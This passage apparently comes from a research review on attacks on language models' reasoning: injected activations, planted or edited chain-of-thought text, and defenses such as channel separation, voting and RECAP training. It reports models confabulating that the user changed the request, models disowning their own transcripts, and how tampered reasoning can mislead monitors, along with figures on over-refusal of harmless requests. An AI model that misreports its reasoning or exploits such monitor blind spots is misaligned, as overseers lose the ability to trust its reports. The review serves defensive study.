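A second kind of tampering alters a model's activations rather than its text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) did this while models processed a request for a haiku. For example, the request might be for a haiku about a cellphone, while the altered activations represented the idea of a quark. Ou tested six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics.

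When Ou told the models to quote the request, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four of the models wrote haikus that Ou could score reliably, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

Warnings in the prompt hardly helped. When the warning named the true topic, 3% of the haikus were about that topic alone (a full recovery) and 5% were about both it and the false one. With an instruction to re-read the request, the figures were 4% and 13%. Each warning was tested on 96 haikus, but these provide less evidence than 96 independent samples would, because repeated samples of the same combination were almost always alike. After accounting for this, the 95% interval for full recovery was still below 8%.

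Some models attributed the conflict to the user. In one chain of thought, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote that the user had asked for a haiku about a quark and then corrected the topic to antibiotics, though this never happened. Such stories appeared in 8% of the model's chains after a vague warning and in 46% after a warning that named the true topic. Ou calls this confabulation, a term from psychology for a fluent explanation from someone who has no access to the real cause.

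The altered activations could have garbled the warning itself, so Ou ran a version that changed only the activations for the final instruction. The request and the warning came earlier and were intact, so the correct words were still available to the model, but it misquoted the topic in 7 of 8 cases.

The experiment changed the model's activations, so it doesn't show what a sentence planted on a web page can do. Changing activations requires access to the running model, and a person with that access could usually replace its output directly. The result matters more for people who monitor written reasoning. The chains of thought contained a coherent account of the wrong task, so a reader can detect the error only by comparing the reasoning with the original request.

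### Noticing edited text

Models are poor at noticing edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They altered half of the chains, told the models that someone might have edited the reasoning, and asked whether anyone had. The models were generally only modestly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly above chance even when the second half of the chain was missing. Without the warning about possible edits, accuracy was at chance.

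The models also did no better with their own chains than with those of other models. That counts against the idea that a model can tell its own reasoning from another model's.

Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. The models did better when the edit stood out. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or reworded step in only a few percent. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below 50% when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning. An attacker would probably choose on-topic text, so success with irrelevant text is weak evidence that the models would detect an attack. None of these edits was designed to add a false claim about the problem, so the study measures whether models notice editing, not errors.

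Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that stronger models have some ability to detect inserted text. They tested trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged its own text. With the most explicit questioning, it caught 95% of insertions in the form of thinking.

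Noticing an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. The table breaks down Opus 4.5's responses to inserted thinking. The two unreported cells are calculated from the totals.

| | Returned to its usual preference | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

In about half of the cases where models resisted the inserted text, they showed no sign of recognizing it as foreign. The text's style mainly affected whether models flagged it, while its disagreement with their usual preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. Testers should therefore measure flagging and resistance separately. Wang and colleagues couldn't write into Opus 4.5's real thinking, so they put the text in its visible reply, formatted as thinking. The figures may differ for text inserted into the real thinking.

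A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Opus 4.5 denied writing the earlier turns in 88% of cases after transcripts in which an AI agent had taken seriously harmful actions. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of such behavior for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the conduct rather than recognizing that it hadn't written the text. Claude Opus 4.6 shows how misleading such a figure can be, since it disowned almost every coding transcript, including most of the successful ones it had produced itself.

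Models seldom report even blatant tampering. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word as the model wrote. Across 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46% by model, and these replies tended to attribute it to a typo, a joke or the user.

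Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Average surprisal rose after the swaps in all 19 models, which Cetoli takes as a sign that every model registered the interference internally. But an out-of-place word makes the text after it harder to predict even if the model doesn't represent the word as tampering. The test also made honest reporting difficult because the program altered the comments too, so one model that tried to describe the substitution wrote that "lantern" had been replaced with "lantern".

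### Noticing altered activations

Research on altered activations instead tests whether a model can report on its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, concept injection. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, and ask the model about its mental states. Since the concept is not in the prompt, a correct report seems to require access to the activations.

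In December 2026, Shiller reviewed a year of these studies in *LLM Introspection* and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. For example, a model that tends to answer yes will seem to detect injections, and one that routinely denies having mental states will seem to miss them. It remains unclear whether the most plausible candidates for real introspection have it, because only their developers can test them in this way.

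A model's ability to detect concepts injected into its activations wouldn't show that it can detect planted sentences, which become part of its ordinary input. Nor would spotting a planted sentence show that it can detect injected concepts, since it could recognize the sentence by its style without any access to its own activations. Neither ability is yet reliable enough to serve as a safeguard.

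A program can detect some tampering much better than the model can. If it saves each step as the model writes it, it can compare the saved copy with the current context and find any later edit exactly. This comparison can't detect a false statement that arrived through a legitimate tool.

### Limiting what an attacker can reach

The most direct defense is to keep outside text out of the reasoning channel, and many closed models already prevent users from writing there. In a case study, Hao and colleagues put the same hint in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to it as something in the assistant's thinking. The model presented the omission as its own decision only when the hint was in the thinking itself. This is a small piece of evidence for separating the channels, since a model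 that attributes an instruction to someone else at least leaves a trace for an investigator.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its label, so labels alone can't keep the channels apart. It is safer to have a program limit what reaches the model, for instance by passing on a single number from a tool and discarding the surrounding prose. An attacker can still supply a false number but can't add text to persuade the model that it is correct.

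Another defense is to have a model answer the original question again in a new context, without the old reasoning, and compare the two answers. This differs from telling the affected model to re-read the question, which failed in Ou's experiment. The evidence for starting over is indirect, since it comes from the finding that the models Phan and colleagues tested recovered less often without the question. Starting over can't help if the attacker has changed the question or the only copy of the data.

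Spot checks protect less well against an attacker than against accidental errors. If a perfect checker examines a random tenth of the steps, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten accidental errors, but it misses a single planted step 90% of the time. The tester should check every step where one error would do serious harm, on the assumption that an attacker will choose those steps.

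Giving each voter an independent context makes tampering harder, because one planted passage then reaches only one voter. If each voter is otherwise wrong 1% of the time, an attacker who controls one voter makes the majority wrong in 1.99% of cases with three voters and 0.06% with five. Controlling two of the five raises this to 3.0%, and controlling three guarantees a wrong majority. These figures assume that the voters use separate sources as well as separate calls, so they don't apply when voters share search results, as in Kota's prediction-market study.

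### Training on misleading reasoning

Training can make a model less likely to follow a planted opening. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a training method tested on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The researchers used reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems.

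For half of the first two groups, the model's thinking began with up to 500 words written by another model. These openings steered it toward complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final response, so the model had to stop following the opening to earn a high reward. Training updated the model only on text it wrote itself.

The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without planted openings. It gives the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge considered safe.

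| Model and training | Nothing planted | Misleading opening | Entire thinking replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, ordinary | 96.8% | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Qwen-14B, ordinary | 99.0% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.5% |

With ordinary training, both models were nearly safe until someone tampered with their reasoning, so a test without planted text would have missed most of the difference between ordinary training and RECAP. RECAP also kept its advantage when the researchers restarted the reasoning and planted the misleading opening three times, scoring 97.4% compared with 69.7% for ordinary training.

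The test openings came from a different model than the training openings, though from the same family. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on openings from a Llama model worked as well as training on openings from a Qwen model, so the method doesn't seem to teach the model to recognize one particular model's style.

In training, planting an opening for every harmful request worked less well than planting one for half of them, apparently because the model got no practice at starting safe reasoning itself. Planting safe openings gave worse results than planting none, since the model could earn the reward by continuing them.

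RECAP also made models less likely to refuse harmless requests. On one set of these requests, Llama-8B gave helpful responses 91.9% of the time after RECAP, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training. This matters because a model could resist harmful openings by refusing more often.

It is unclear whether the method would work against planted errors in mathematics. Peng and colleagues planted no errors in the mathematics problems during training and leave that extension to future work. They note that many different lines of reasoning can lead to both right and wrong answers, which makes it harder to choose useful flawed examples. A judge can also recognize an unsafe response without knowing how the model reached it, but may not be able to tell that a sum is wrong just by looking at it.

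### Using the same weakness to correct a model

Operators can use this susceptibility to improve a model's reasoning by inserting a reminder or a better step into its chain of thought. Before developing RECAP, Peng and colleagues had several models continue from reasoning written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the safest of the five R1-Distill models they compared. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 14.0% to 51.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 35.9% to 63.6%. But the score of Qwen3-4B, which started out safer, fell from 95.2% to 84.4%. Operators who insert another model's reasoning therefore need to know that it is better than what the receiving model would have written.

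On the MATH500 mathematics benchmark, an opening from the 32-billion-parameter model raised the smallest model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%, while an opening from the smallest model lowered the largest model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the procedure itself, because the 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points when it started from its own reasoning.

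Training against tampering could make an operator's corrections less effective, because a model that rejects any text it didn't write would resist an operator as well as an attacker. RECAP may avoid this problem because it rewards models for good final responses, not for detecting inserted text, but a tester should confirm that a trained model still accepts the operator's corrections.
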